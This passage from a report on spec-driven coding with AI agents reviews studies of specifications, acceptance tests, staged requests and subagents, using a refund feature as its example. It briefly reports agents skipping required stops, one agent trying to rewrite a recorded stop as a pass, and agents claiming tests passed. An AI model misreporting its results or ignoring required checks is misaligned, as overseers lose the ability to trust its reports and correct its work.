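1. They combined the qualities of good requirements in an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, with guidance from nine spec-driven toolkits. This gave them ten dimensions, such as unambiguous, verifiable and complete.
2. They narrowed 850 candidate projects on GitHub down to 114 that used specifications to guide agents.
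3. Two researchers scored the projects from 0 to 3 on every dimension.
4. For each dimension, they took roughly the top-scoring fifth of projects and identified what the authors of those specifications had done. This produced the 40 practices.
5. They compared the practices with 30 blog posts, guides and similar sources, which added none, and showed them to 15 practitioners. A majority endorsed every practice.

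Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the third of projects with the best specifications, and 20.4% in the third with the worst. The top third's code was also about 15% less complex by a standard measure. But automated analysis found almost the same number of bugs per thousand lines in both groups (0.235 and 0.248).

The top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third, so a good specification may be a sign of a larger and better-run project. The bug-fix figure also depends on how developers label their commits. Because the researchers selected the practices by scoring documents rather than by testing agents, EPIC is a sensible checklist, but its practices are not known to improve the result.

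Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied the logs of a workflow they designed for Claude Code. The user must approve each document before the next stage begins, and a subagent reviews each document against a fixed list of defects. After each block of tasks, the main agent checks for changes to files not declared in the tasks. The logs cover nine features in seven projects, all run by Abdo and Brom. Five of the nine produced books, research material or a paper rather than software.

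The reviews of the documents found more problems than the checks on file changes did. In the four projects with surviving review reports, the reviewer found a blocking defect in the first version of 15 of 20 documents, including every specification. The most common defects were technical claims without evidence, subjective acceptance criteria and checks that couldn't run as written. Nobody independently confirmed these defects, though, and Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

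The file check flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 cases. A cloud-sync program caused six, and the subagent doing the tasks caused one. The rules required the main agent to stop work in all 11 cases, but it stopped in only four. It once tried to rewrite a recorded stop as a pass. The study had no comparison group without the gates, so it describes how the process ran but doesn't show whether the process improved the work.

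None of the three studies gave agents the same task with and without a specification. The experiments in earlier sections, in which the same agents did far better with complete requirements, are better evidence. They support writing the requirements down, but they don't show that any particular set of templates, stages and approvals is worth the effort.

### Acceptance tests as the condition for stopping

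Acceptance tests are the part of the specification that a computer can run, so the harness can use them to decide when the agent may stop. For refunds, the procedure could be:

1. The agent drafts a test for each example in the specification, and someone who knows the refund policy checks the expected results.
2. The user runs the tests before the agent writes any other code. The refund tests should fail and the public interface tests should pass. If a refund test already passes, it probably isn't testing the new feature.
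3. The user sets the harness to block changes to these test files.
4. The agent works until `make check-refunds` passes.
5. The user tries a few further examples that the agent hasn't seen, in case the code handles only the tested ones.

The test for the first behaviour could look like this, with helper functions that create the invoice and supply the manager's approval:

```python
def test_limit_counts_earlier_refunds(app):
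    invoice = app.paid_invoice(amount_minor=10000, currency="USD")
    app.refund(invoice, 6000)
    app.refund(invoice, 3000)
    assert app.refund(invoice, 1001).refused
    assert app.refund(invoice, 1000).succeeded
```

A manager who can't program can still check the four amounts.

The user can ask the agent to run the tests and keep working until they pass, but the agent may ignore the request. Claude Code has a `/goal` command, which sets a condition that a separate evaluator checks after every turn. The strictest option is the hook described earlier. Whichever option they use, Anthropic advises users to ask for the test output rather than accept the agent's word that the tests passed.

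The person's check in step 1 matters because an agent's own tests tend to repeat its wrong guesses. Nearly all the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed relied on tests written by agents. A developer Claudino and colleagues interviewed described being told that 780 tests had passed and not knowing what they covered. Most of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees who set or checked the acceptance criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, didn't describe verification as a problem. This is only an association, but checking a dozen expected results takes much less time than reading all the code.

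Some requirements can't be written as tests. An agent can't tell from "The refund screen should be easy to use" when to stop, so the specification should assign that judgement to a person.

### Test-driven development inside the agent loop

In test-driven development, a programmer writes one failing test, adds just enough code to make it pass, tidies the code, and repeats. Developers often tell agents to work this way. In *TDD inside the agent loop*, Birgitta Böckeler tested whether it helps when no person looks at the tests along the way.

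Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new programs for a small, a medium and a larger task, all self-contained business logic. The instructions for every run required tests covering at least 80% of the code, and some also required test-driven development. A separate agent checked how well the test-driven runs had followed the method. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the programs without being told how Sonnet had written them. Each of the five batches had two programs from test-driven runs and two from ordinary runs. One batch also had two programs from runs in which Sonnet wrote the tests first but didn't work in small steps.

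Böckeler found no clear benefit from test-driven development. In three of the five batches, Opus ranked both ordinary programs above both test-driven ones. In another, after Böckeler had strengthened the instructions, one test-driven program came first and the other last. On the larger task, the ordinary programs came first and last.

The tests were no better either. Böckeler measured them with mutation testing, which puts small faults into the code and counts how many the tests catch. On the medium task, the tests caught 84% and 90% of the faults in the ordinary programs, and between 77% and 90% in the test-driven ones. The test-driven runs used about 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens. The difference in cost is smaller than that, because the count includes tokens reread from the session history, which are cheaper.

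Opus later looked at the session records and suggested a reason: in the ordinary runs the agent designed the whole program before writing code, whereas in the test-driven runs it tended to keep the structure the first test led to. In those runs, the agent didn't build a behaviour unless it thought to write a test for it.

The trial is too small to show that test-driven development makes agents worse. All three medium batches reused the same two ordinary programs, and Opus ranked those two in opposite orders in the first and second rounds. That variation in its rankings could account for some of the differences between methods.

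The result also isn't evidence against acceptance tests that a person has checked. Böckeler tested a workflow that leaves the person out, and no longer tells agents to write tests first, but still wants solid tests and measures them with mutation testing. A user can likewise specify which checks the finished software must pass and let the agent decide in what order to write code and tests.

### Long, outdated and overlooked instructions

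A long specification may not get read at all. Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read their specifications only in part or had other agents review them. If an agent drafts the specification, its guesses in any part that nobody reads become requirements.

Monperrus recommends keeping a specification under 1,500 words. Claude Code built a working coding agent from a 926-word specification, and that agent then built another from the same document. So a short specification can be enough, at least for a small program of a kind that models probably know well. Monperrus didn't test longer or shorter versions. For refunds, one page is enough because the existing code supplies the rest.

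Documents also go out of date, and agents tend to follow them anyway. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specifies one convention and the code consistently uses another. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but generally still followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

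Xu and Wu attribute this to how the harness presents the two sources. It gives the model the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which models learn to give less weight. They added a sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report the conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewrites stopped.

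That sentence assumes the code is right. If the company has just decided to store all amounts in cents and hasn't converted the old code yet, an agent following the sentence would continue the old practice. A specification for a new feature also deliberately differs from the existing code. It is safer to limit the sentence to coding conventions and state that the current specification determines what the software should do. Once the feature is finished, the team can delete the specification or mark it as a historical record, and keep the acceptance tests, which fail visibly when the behaviour changes.

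Agents may be more likely to miss an important rule in a long document, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic warns that Claude ignores instructions in bloated files. Gloaguen and colleagues found that a file's length had no significant effect on task success, but they didn't measure whether agents followed a particular rule less often in a longer file. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study of 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which the file's structure had no detectable effect on compliance, though compliance did seem to fall as the agent wrote more functions in a session.

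Agents often break rules whether the file is long or short. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions against agents' commits in open-source projects and found average compliance of 59.8%. Agents followed most instructions either always or never. Abdo and Brom report that on *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark based on the rules developers give to coding agents, the best system followed 70.1% of individual rules, and only 19.0% of tasks met every rule.

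Cutting unnecessary lines still helps human readers, but an important rule needs an automatic check too. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also cites a system that converts the rules in AGENTS.md into checks outside the model. With those checks, agents complied 88.3% of the time, compared with 67.0% with the written rules alone. In the refund specification, the tests in `tests/public_api` check the rule about other companies' programs, even if the agent overlooks the written rule.

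## The whole specification at once or one requirement at a time

Someone with a finished specification for refunds still has to decide whether to give an agent all eight requirements at once or one at a time. Experiments have had mixed results. In a recent comparison of 12 models, agents succeeded more often when they got the requirements in stages, but in three other experiments they did better when they got all the requirements at the start.

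### The same tasks delegated three ways

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks from 34 open-source projects. Each task extends existing software in two to eight stages. In one task, which uses the drawing program Excalidraw, the first request is for a menu for growing a new shape out of a selected one. Later requests are for an arrow that joins the two shapes, for the arrow to reroute when someone drags a shape, and eventually for blur and clipping effects.

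One agent wrote the tests and another wrote a reference solution, and neither could see the other's work. Human reviewers then ran every stage of the reference solution and checked that the tests followed from the requirements. All 12 models used Claude Code and attempted each task once under each of three arrangements:

- **Upfront:** The agent gets the complete specification and no further messages.
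- **Staged:** The agent gets one request per stage, all in the same session. The simulated user adds requirements but doesn't report bugs.
- **Staged with correction:** The simulated user also reports up to two visible problems at a time. The agent gets at most two attempts at repairs before the next stage begins.

The final tests are the same in all three. A run succeeds only if the software meets every requirement and everything that worked before the task still works.

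| | Upfront | Staged | Staged with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |
| Success, GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Success, Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Tasks that no model solved | 20 | 14 | 9 |
| Mean tokens per run, all 12 models | 6.9 million | 12.1 million | 17.8 million |
| Mean tokens per run, GPT-6 Astra | 1.6 million | 8.2 million | 8.9 million |

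Every model did better with staged requests than with the complete specification, by an average of 11.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.1 to 18.6). Correction added another 12.4 points (interval 8.3 to 17.1).

The gains came with higher token use, which rose by 75% with staging and by a further 47.2% with correction. GPT-6 Astra used more than five times as many tokens in staged runs as in upfront ones. For the same number of tokens, a user could have run it five times on the complete specification and kept a version that passed the acceptance tests. Feng and colleagues ran each combination only once, so their results don't show whether staging or repeated upfront runs would have worked better.

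A failure report rarely led to a complete repair. Of 733 stages that failed at first, only 113 (15.4%) became fully correct within two revisions, 95 of them after the first. Agents also broke features that had worked. Of 642 requirements that passed and were retested at a later stage, 73 (11.4%) then failed. In one run on the chat application NextChat, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage after a report, then introduced a crash while revising the second. It kept adding features in the remaining four stages without fixing the crash, and finished with one of six requirements working.

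The researchers also reviewed all 263 runs that failed despite correction. In 75.3% of them, the agent had skipped a relevant check of the path a user would take, or had checked something else in its place. One agent's test of an internal merge routine passed while the live service still used the old code. The same mistake with refunds would be to test the new calculation in `billing/refunds.py` while the button on the invoice page still refunds the full amount.

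### Step size wasn't the only difference

An agent gets about three chances to work in a staged run but only one in an upfront run. Each new request restarts the loop after the agent has decided that it is finished, and it may notice an earlier mistake when it returns to the code. The upfront agent might have gained some of the same 11 points if someone had told it to check the specification again and continue.

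Staged agents also got information that a real user could get only by testing the code. Before each later request, the benchmark checked whether the behaviour already worked, and the request covered only what was missing. This probably didn't matter much, because only 4.5% of later requirements already worked when they were due to be requested.

Users can also report bugs after handing over the whole specification, but this arrangement wasn't tested, so the difference between 40.3% and 64.1% doesn't measure the effect of smaller steps.

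The failure reports do seem to have caused most of the second gain, despite the low repair rate. Of the 469 successful runs in the arrangement with correction, 100 received at least one report. The other 369 received none, which is close to the 378 successes without correction. But results varied a lot from run to run. In 57 of the 119 cases where a model failed a task without correction and solved it in the arrangement with correction, the successful run hadn't received a report.

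The choice of tasks may also favour staging. Of the 61 tasks, 33 have only two stages. Later requirements add to earlier ones and never replace them, and the researchers had already put the stages in a workable order. For 32 of the 147 later requirements, the new capability had little in common with the previous request except the project. One task, for example, combines checking a server's modules with formatting lengths of time, so an agent can build the first part just as well without knowing about the second.

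Staging didn't help on the nine TypeScript tasks, six of which have five or more stages. The success rate was 12.0% with upfront specifications and 10.2% with staged requests. Nine tasks are too few to show that longer sequences remove the benefit, but this result is a reason not to assume the average gain applies to a job with eight stages.

### How errors add up over eight requirements

An agent that meets each of the eight refund requirements with probability 0.9, independently, meets all of them in only 43% of runs, as an earlier section calculated. Checking and repair can raise that figure. If $p$ is the chance of meeting a requirement at the first attempt, $r$ is the share of misses that someone catches and repairs, and $n$ is the number of requirements, then the chance of meeting them all is

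$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

With $p = 0.9$ and half the misses repaired, each requirement works 95% of the time, and all eight work in $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$ of runs. For all eight to work in 90% of runs, the user and the agent would have to repair about 87% of the misses. At the stages with correction in FeatureLoop, agents repaired only 20% of the individual later requirements that had failed. At that rate, all eight refund requirements would work in 51% of runs.

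Step size doesn't appear in the formula, so smaller steps improve the result only if they make the agent more likely to get each requirement right or lead someone to find and repair more of the mistakes. If the work is split into eight requests but nothing is tested between them, $r$ stays at zero.

Smaller steps can also make things worse, because each new change can break earlier work. Suppose each of the first seven requirements, once it works, has an 11.4% chance of breaking before the end. Without repairs, the chance that all eight work then falls from 43% to 18%:

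$$0.9 \times (0.9 \times 0.886)^7 \approx 0.18$$

Rerunning all the earlier tests after each step reveals this kind of damage while the change that caused it is still small.

These figures assume that mistakes are independent, but in real code one mistake can disable several features at once. Of the 69 FeatureLoop runs that failed mainly because the program wouldn't build or run, 65 met none of the final requirements. For a given average, this clustering raises the chance of meeting every requirement, because the failures fall in fewer runs. If each of eight requirements is met 90% of the time, the chance of meeting all eight can range from 20%, if no run misses more than one, to 90%, if all the misses fall in the same runs.

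GPT-6 Astra's results fit the clustered pattern. With correction, it met an average of 82.2% of each task's requirements. Given how many stages the tasks have, it would have met every requirement in roughly 54% of runs if its failures were independent, but it did so in 72.1%. Some of that difference comes from the mix of easy and hard tasks.

Repairing one requirement can also affect another. If partial refunds and the audit log use the same rounding function, a correction for one can change the amounts in the other. In FeatureLoop, 20.9% of successful repairs of individual requirements still left another stated requirement unmet.

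### Experiments in which gradual disclosure did worse

The best-known evidence against giving requirements one at a time predates most current agents. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, such as writing a Python function or a database query. The first message gave only the general aim, and each later message added at most one detail. The model could attempt an answer at any point.

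Across 15 models, scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction came in separate pieces than when it came complete. GPT-4.1, for instance, wrote a correct Python function 96.6% of the time with the complete instruction and 72.6% with the pieces. Models that received all the pieces in one bulleted list kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording wasn't the main cause of the drop.

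The models became much less consistent. Their best results for a given instruction fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled. They tended to propose a complete solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on that answer even after a later message contradicted it. Repeating every detail in a final message, with the earlier attempts still in the conversation, raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, still well below the 93.0% it achieved when it received the complete instruction at the start.

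These models could only write answers, without running their code or being told what was wrong with it. The study is therefore better evidence about early guesses in a conversation than about how well a current coding agent works in stages.

Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When the Specification Emerges*, tested Claude Code and Codex on methods from 20 machine-learning papers. In one condition, the agent received the whole paper in a single prompt. In the other, it received about 60 requests that started from a loose idea and gradually arrived at the paper's method. A judging model scored 371 components of the finished software from 0 (absent) to 4 (faithful to the paper). The researchers also measured how much of the earlier modules' functionality the final system used.

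| | Whole paper at once | About 60 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: mean component score | 3.03 | 2.72 |
| Claude Code: share of earlier modules' public parts in use | 30% | 15% |
| Codex: mean component score | 3.25 | 3.24 |
| Codex: share of earlier modules' public parts in use | 29% | 15% |

On the two measures combined, giving the agent the whole paper at once produced the better result for 16 of the 20 papers with Claude Code and 14 with Codex. In one gradual run, the agent correctly built a module that updated three quantities, but when it later assembled the complete model, it bypassed that module and left out one of the updates. Again, the agents' own tests did not reliably detect such losses.

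Yan and colleagues then gave the agent an external record of the design decisions and the structure of the code, with a short briefing before each request. Claude Code's mean component score rose to 3.00, which recovered 90% of the loss. Much of the loss therefore seems to have come from the agent losing track of earlier decisions. However, the system also started fresh sessions when the context ran short, and the researchers didn't test its parts separately. The two conditions also didn't provide quite the same information. The requests stated only about two-thirds of the components explicitly, and the agent had to work out nearly all the rest from several messages.

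*SWE-INTERACT* also has a single-prompt baseline, but its results are the reverse of FeatureLoop's. It ran 75 tasks from existing coding benchmarks, first with their full instructions and then with the simulated user who reveals requirements gradually. This user started with a brief, vague description and could read the agent's code but not run it.

| Model | Full instructions | Simulated user | Increase in cost |
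|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 3.5 times |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | 2.1 times |

The number of messages explains only a small part of this drop. In another test, a plainer simulated user gave more information at a time, which cut the average from about seven exchanges to fewer than four for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Both models then solved 29.3% of the tasks, compared with 22.7% and 25.3% with the more demanding user, but this was still far below their results with full instructions.

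Some of the remaining gap may come from requirements that the simulated user changed or left out. The original tests often depend on exact names, and about 12% of the causes assigned to failed runs were requirements the simulated user never mentioned. Forgotten requirements and technical mistakes each made up about a third. The simulated user's omissions are a flaw in the experiment, but real users leave things out too.

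### When the agent builds on its own code

An agent that works in stages also has to extend what it built before. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 problems that have 196 checkpoints in total. In one, the agent writes a program that searches source code. The first version needs to handle only Python. The second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout the first version has to rewrite much of it later.

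Each checkpoint starts a new session with the existing code and the new requirements, but without the earlier conversation. None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, or 28.1% if the tests for earlier requirements are left out. So at nearly half the checkpoints where its code met the new requirements, the code failed a test for an earlier one.

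The code also became harder to work with. The share of its complexity found in functions with many branches rose in 77% of the attempts, and duplicated or needlessly long code increased in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and the end.

Human-written code also gets worse, but more slowly. In 473 open-source Python projects, complexity became more concentrated in 53% of cases, and the typical increase per step was about a fifth of the agents' average. The comparison is rough because one commit in a mature project usually changes less code than a new checkpoint does.

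Telling the agents to avoid bad habits improved their initial code but didn't slow its decline in quality. With such a prompt, the most complicated functions in GPT-5.5's code contained 21% of the code's complexity on average, instead of 49%, but the model passed 9.2% of checkpoints instead of 14.8%. Asking for a written plan first also lowered the share of checkpoints it passed, to 8.2%.

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski and colleagues didn't test whether these agents would have done better with all the requirements at once. They also removed any problem that a leading agent could solve in one attempt. The agents never saw the earlier specifications again, so they could work out the old requirements only from the code. A team that keeps its specification and acceptance tests in the repository gives the agent much more information.

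Agents had similar trouble on other benchmarks. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) has 26 tasks with 5 to 15 rounds each, and some rounds introduce requirements that conflict with earlier ones. Only two of the 13 agents earned more than half the available credit over multiple rounds, and an agent's success in single rounds could overstate its reliability over a whole task. In *EvoWeb* (2026), 14 models worked through 320 requests across 32 web applications. They consistently had more difficulty connecting a new feature to earlier ones than building something new.

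### Why the results differ

Three things could explain the disagreement: whether the agent knew the whole goal, whether it could check its work, and what code it had to build on. Here is how the four experiments with an upfront baseline compare:

| Experiment | What the staged agent knew at the start | How it could check its work | What it built on | Upfront result | Staged result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
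| Feng and colleagues | Usually a definite first part | Running the software | An existing project and its own changes | 40.3% | 51.6% |
| Laban and colleagues | The general aim | It couldn't run anything | Its own earlier answers | About 90% | About 65% |
| Yan and colleagues | A loose idea of the method | Running the software and its own tests | Its own code | 3.03 out of 4 (Claude Code) | 2.72 out of 4 |
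| *SWE-INTERACT* | A vague outline of the feature | Running the software, plus comments from the user | An existing project and its own changes | 50.7% (Opus 4.8) | 26.7% |

None of the staged agents knew the whole goal at the start, so not knowing it can't by itself explain why the results went in opposite directions. The agents in the 2025 conversations couldn't run code, which may explain some of their losses, but the agents in *SWE-INTERACT* had ordinary coding tools and still did much worse. They also worked in existing projects, as the agents in FeatureLoop did.

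The difference in the first request is a more likely explanation. In FeatureLoop, the first request usually describes a part that the agent can finish, and 75.3% of staged runs had that part working within the first response. In *SWE-INTERACT*, the first request vaguely outlines the whole feature. The agent plans and builds a complete version based on its guesses, which the user then corrects piece by piece.

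For refunds, the first approach would begin with "Add partial refunds, with these limits and these rounding rules". The second would begin with "Add refunds", and the manager would explain what was wrong with each version. Both could take eight messages, but in the second the agent makes decisions about approval, time limits and logging before anyone tells it the rules, and then has to find and undo the wrong ones.

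This explanation fits the four results, but nobody has tested it by changing only the first request. A definite first part also isn't always enough. The problems in *SlopCodeBench* begin with one, but their later requirements are hard to fit into the original design, and the agents handled them badly. This happens less often in FeatureLoop because many of its later requirements are separate additions to software that already has a structure.

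### An experiment that would separate the causes

All these experiments changed several things at once. To separate them, researchers could give the same tasks to the same agent in four ways:

| Arrangement | What the agent knows at the start | What each request asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | The whole specification | Build everything, with no further messages. |
| Everything at once, with reminders | The whole specification | Build everything, then check the specification again and continue. |
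| Small steps with the full picture | The whole specification | Build only the next requirement, then stop. |
| Small steps with gradual disclosure | The first requirement | Build the requirement in this message. |

The last three arrangements should have the same number of messages and the same token limit. Comparing the first two would then show how much an agent gains from being sent back to work. If small steps with the whole specification visible produce better results than reminders, the step size would probably be the reason. Comparing the two small-step versions would show how much the agent's results suffer when it doesn't know the later requirements.

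Each arrangement would need several runs per task because FeatureLoop's results varied so much between runs. The researchers could then repeat all four arrangements with the same rules for reporting failures, to see whether correction helps as much after one large request as between small ones. FeatureLoop already provides the first and last, so for its tasks they would only need to add the middle two, the repeated runs and the matched limits.

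*SpecPath and Specification-Path Sensitivity* (2026), a blog post, describes tests in which agents receive logically identical final specifications through different sequences of messages. According to the post, an agent may write correct code after one clean prompt but broken code after a series of refinements. This is a reason to restate the current requirements in full after several changes, though such tests don't isolate the effect of smaller steps.

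The tasks would also need later requirements that affect the early design, such as the rule that a manager must approve each refund. An agent that knows only about partial refunds will probably send the money as soon as someone clicks the button. When it learns about the approval rule, it has to separate the request from the payment, store refunds awaiting approval, and decide whether they count towards the limit on the invoice. An agent with the whole specification can include a waiting state from the start, even if the first request asks only for partial refunds and rounding.

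## Dividing a large job into subtasks and among several agents

Even when a user gives a complete specification in one message, a person or a program still has to divide the work into parts and put them in order. Running several agents at once costs several times as much as running one, and in the most detailed comparison it improved results on typical tasks only slightly.

### Four ways to divide the work

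| Arrangement | How it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with its own plan | The agent reads the specification, lists the parts and builds them in one session. | It skips a part or stops too early. |
| A fixed list of subtasks | The user or an agent writes the list beforehand, and the harness runs it in order. | A mistake in an early subtask carries over into the later ones. |
| A program that chooses the next subtask | Ordinary code checks each result, then decides whether to continue, retry or take another route. | Somebody has to write the program and its checks. |
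| A main agent with subagents | The main agent assigns parts to subagents, which often work at the same time, and combines the results. | The parts don't fit together, and every subagent adds to the cost. |

In all four, the whole specification is available from the start, unlike when a user sends staged requests.

### Where to cut

Each part should be a thin slice that works from end to end, so that somebody can already use it for something, however small. It should have its own check, and agents that work at the same time should share as few files as possible. The refund specification divides fairly well into five slices, once someone has settled whether managers may approve their own requests:

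| Slice | Check | Needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff request a refund of a whole payment, a manager approves it, and the fake payment provider pays it. | No money moves before approval. | Nothing |
| 2. Staff can refund part of a payment. | After refunds of $60 and $30 on $100, $10.01 fails and $10.00 succeeds. | Slice 1 |
| 3. The application refuses late requests. | For a payment at noon on 1 June, a request at 12:01 on 1 July fails. | Slice 1 |
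| 4. Repeated requests pay only once. | Two clicks produce one payment. | Slice 1 |
| 5. The log records refunds and refused attempts. | Each refusal in slices 2 and 3 leaves an entry. | Slices 2 and 3 |

The public interface tests run after every slice, and the fake mail server stays in place throughout. Slice 1 contains the approval step because adding a waiting state later would mean rebuilding the payment code.

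A bad division would give the database tables to one agent, the calculations to another, the public API endpoints to a third and the refund screen to a fourth. Nobody could issue a refund until all four had finished, and each agent would have to guess what the others were building. The agents writing the calculations and the endpoints might each leave the check for a manager's approval to the other. Their code could pass its own tests and still let anyone who can open an invoice issue a refund without approval.

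Giving each of the eight requirements to a different agent would not be much better, because most of the requirements affect `billing/refunds.py`. Slices 2, 3 and 4 all involve that file too, so one agent should probably build them one after another.

### Putting dependent parts in order

A part is ready when everything it depends on is finished. If $C$ is the set of finished parts and $P(v)$ is the set of parts that $v$ needs first, the parts that are ready are

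$$R = \{v \notin C : P(v) \subseteq C\}$$

After slice 1, this set contains slices 2, 3 and 4. Slice 5 joins it once slices 2 and 3 are done.

Agents often get such dependencies wrong. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) contains 112 tasks built from more than 5,300 separately testable parts. The tasks came from 57 university programming projects, 29 series of changes to open-source software and 26 groups of research papers that build on one another. The researchers worked out the order of the parts from the reference code, where one part depends on another if, for example, it imports or extends something the other introduced.

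The agents received all the requirements at once and could build them in any order. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code did best, completing 17.0% of tasks on its own and 25.0% when the harness restarted it on unfinished work. Without restarts, it completed about a quarter of the university projects but only one of the 29 series of open-source changes.

In one part of the study, each agent had to write down which requirements depended on which. Claude Code's plans scored 0.71 out of 1 for agreement with the dependencies in the reference code, and Codex's scored 0.67. Both harnesses planned to work on more parts at once than those dependencies allowed, by 8% and 14%. Li and colleagues found that most of the extra parallel work had to be done in sequence. The simplest harness, mini-swe-agent, planned too little parallel work, putting almost everything in a single chain.

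Some of the disagreement may come from the reference, which can miss dependencies that run through configuration files or data formats. The agents also broke some of what they had built. Of the behaviour that had passed its tests, 7.1% later failed with Claude Code and 4.8% with Codex. The agents weren't told which parts had passed, so better feedback might have prevented some of these failures.

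The study also compares four ways of keeping an agent working. Claude's dynamic workflows, which give parts of a task to separate workers, completed 24.1% of tasks, while a loop that repeatedly starts a new agent on the remaining work completed 7.8%. But each method used a different model, so the results don't show which method is best.

A user can avoid some of these mistakes by listing the dependencies in the specification, as in the "Needs first" column above, and having the harness run all the earlier checks after each part.

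### Retrying one subtask instead of the whole job

Dividing a job can reduce the work needed to recover from a mistake, but only if the harness can rerun the failed part alone. *Runtime-Structured Task Decomposition for Agentic Coding Systems* (Asthana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of giving work to the older model GPT-4: a single prompt, a fixed sequence of subtasks, and the same subtasks controlled by a program that checks each result.

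They used two small jobs. In one, the model had to explain why a payment service had run out of memory, which they divided into five subtasks. In the other, it had to repair three bugs in a two-file program, which they divided into four. They ran each version ten times and measured the average number of tokens:

| | Single prompt | Fixed subtasks | Program-controlled subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory failure: normal run | 904 | 2,553 | 2,716 |
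| Memory failure: retry | 904 | 1,632 | 436 |
| Three bugs: normal run | 703 | 2,181 | 2,225 |
| Three bugs: retry | 703 | 933 | 460 |

When the diagnosis of the memory failure went wrong, the fixed sequence repeated it and the two subtasks that followed, which cost more than rerunning the single prompt. The program repeated only the diagnosis, because it checks each result before the next subtask can use it. A fixed list with a check after every item would probably save about as much.

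The saving applies only to retries. In a normal run on the memory failure, the program-controlled version used 1,812 more tokens than the single prompt. It saved 468 tokens per retry, so an average run would need almost four retries to break even. Failures were so rare (2 of 140 subtask runs) that Asthana and colleagues had to simulate them. The 460 tokens for the bug repair also seem to cover only a new repair, while the fixed sequence's 933 include testing it again.

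All three versions solved both jobs in every run, so the experiment doesn't show whether dividing the work improves the result. Selective retry should matter more when a subtask takes an agent an hour and its check takes a minute. For refunds, the agent can commit the code after each slice that passes. If slice 4 fails, it can return to the last working version and repeat only that slice.

### What parallel subagents add on typical tasks

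In one Anthropic project, several Claude agents worked in parallel, with instructions to break the problem into small pieces and decide what to do next. They wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that can build a working Linux kernel. The project doesn't show whether a single agent with the same budget would have done as well.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang made that comparison in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), using tasks in which an agent builds a whole program or library. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, the agent gets a written specification of a Python library. In ProgramBench, it gets a program's documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but whose code it can't read. Both benchmarks use hidden tests to score the result and give partial credit.

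The agents ran in Codex. In one arrangement, one agent worked alone. In the other, an extra sentence in the prompt allowed the main agent to delegate independent parts to as many as 20 subagents at once if it found this useful. Each run lasted until the agent declared the work finished or four hours had passed.

| Benchmark and model | Score, one agent | Score, with subagents | Cost, one agent | Cost, with subagents |
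|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

(The researchers priced all three models at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, so the costs really compare token use.)

Subagents raised the average score by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. These gains may be slightly overstated. More than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from a single task, and the median gain was 1.5 points. Two runs of the same arrangement on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, and when the researchers repeated the comparison, the other arrangement came out ahead on a third of the tasks. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better.

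Using a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for the subagents didn't help. Scores were about 2 points lower than with a single Sol agent on both benchmarks, and the runs still cost more.

Subagents didn't always save time either. On NL2Repo, the code passed 47.2% of the tests after five minutes with subagents, compared with 16.9% with one agent, because those tests check each module separately. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so nothing passes until a file connects the modules. With subagents, the main agent usually wrote that file later than a single agent did, and subagents gave no early lead. The same thing would happen to refunds in the bad division above.

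A smaller trial of Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code had similar results. On ten ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. On ten NL2Repo tasks, the score fell from 94.4% to 90.5%, mainly because the runs with subagents left out some helper code in one task.

### Checking more before stopping

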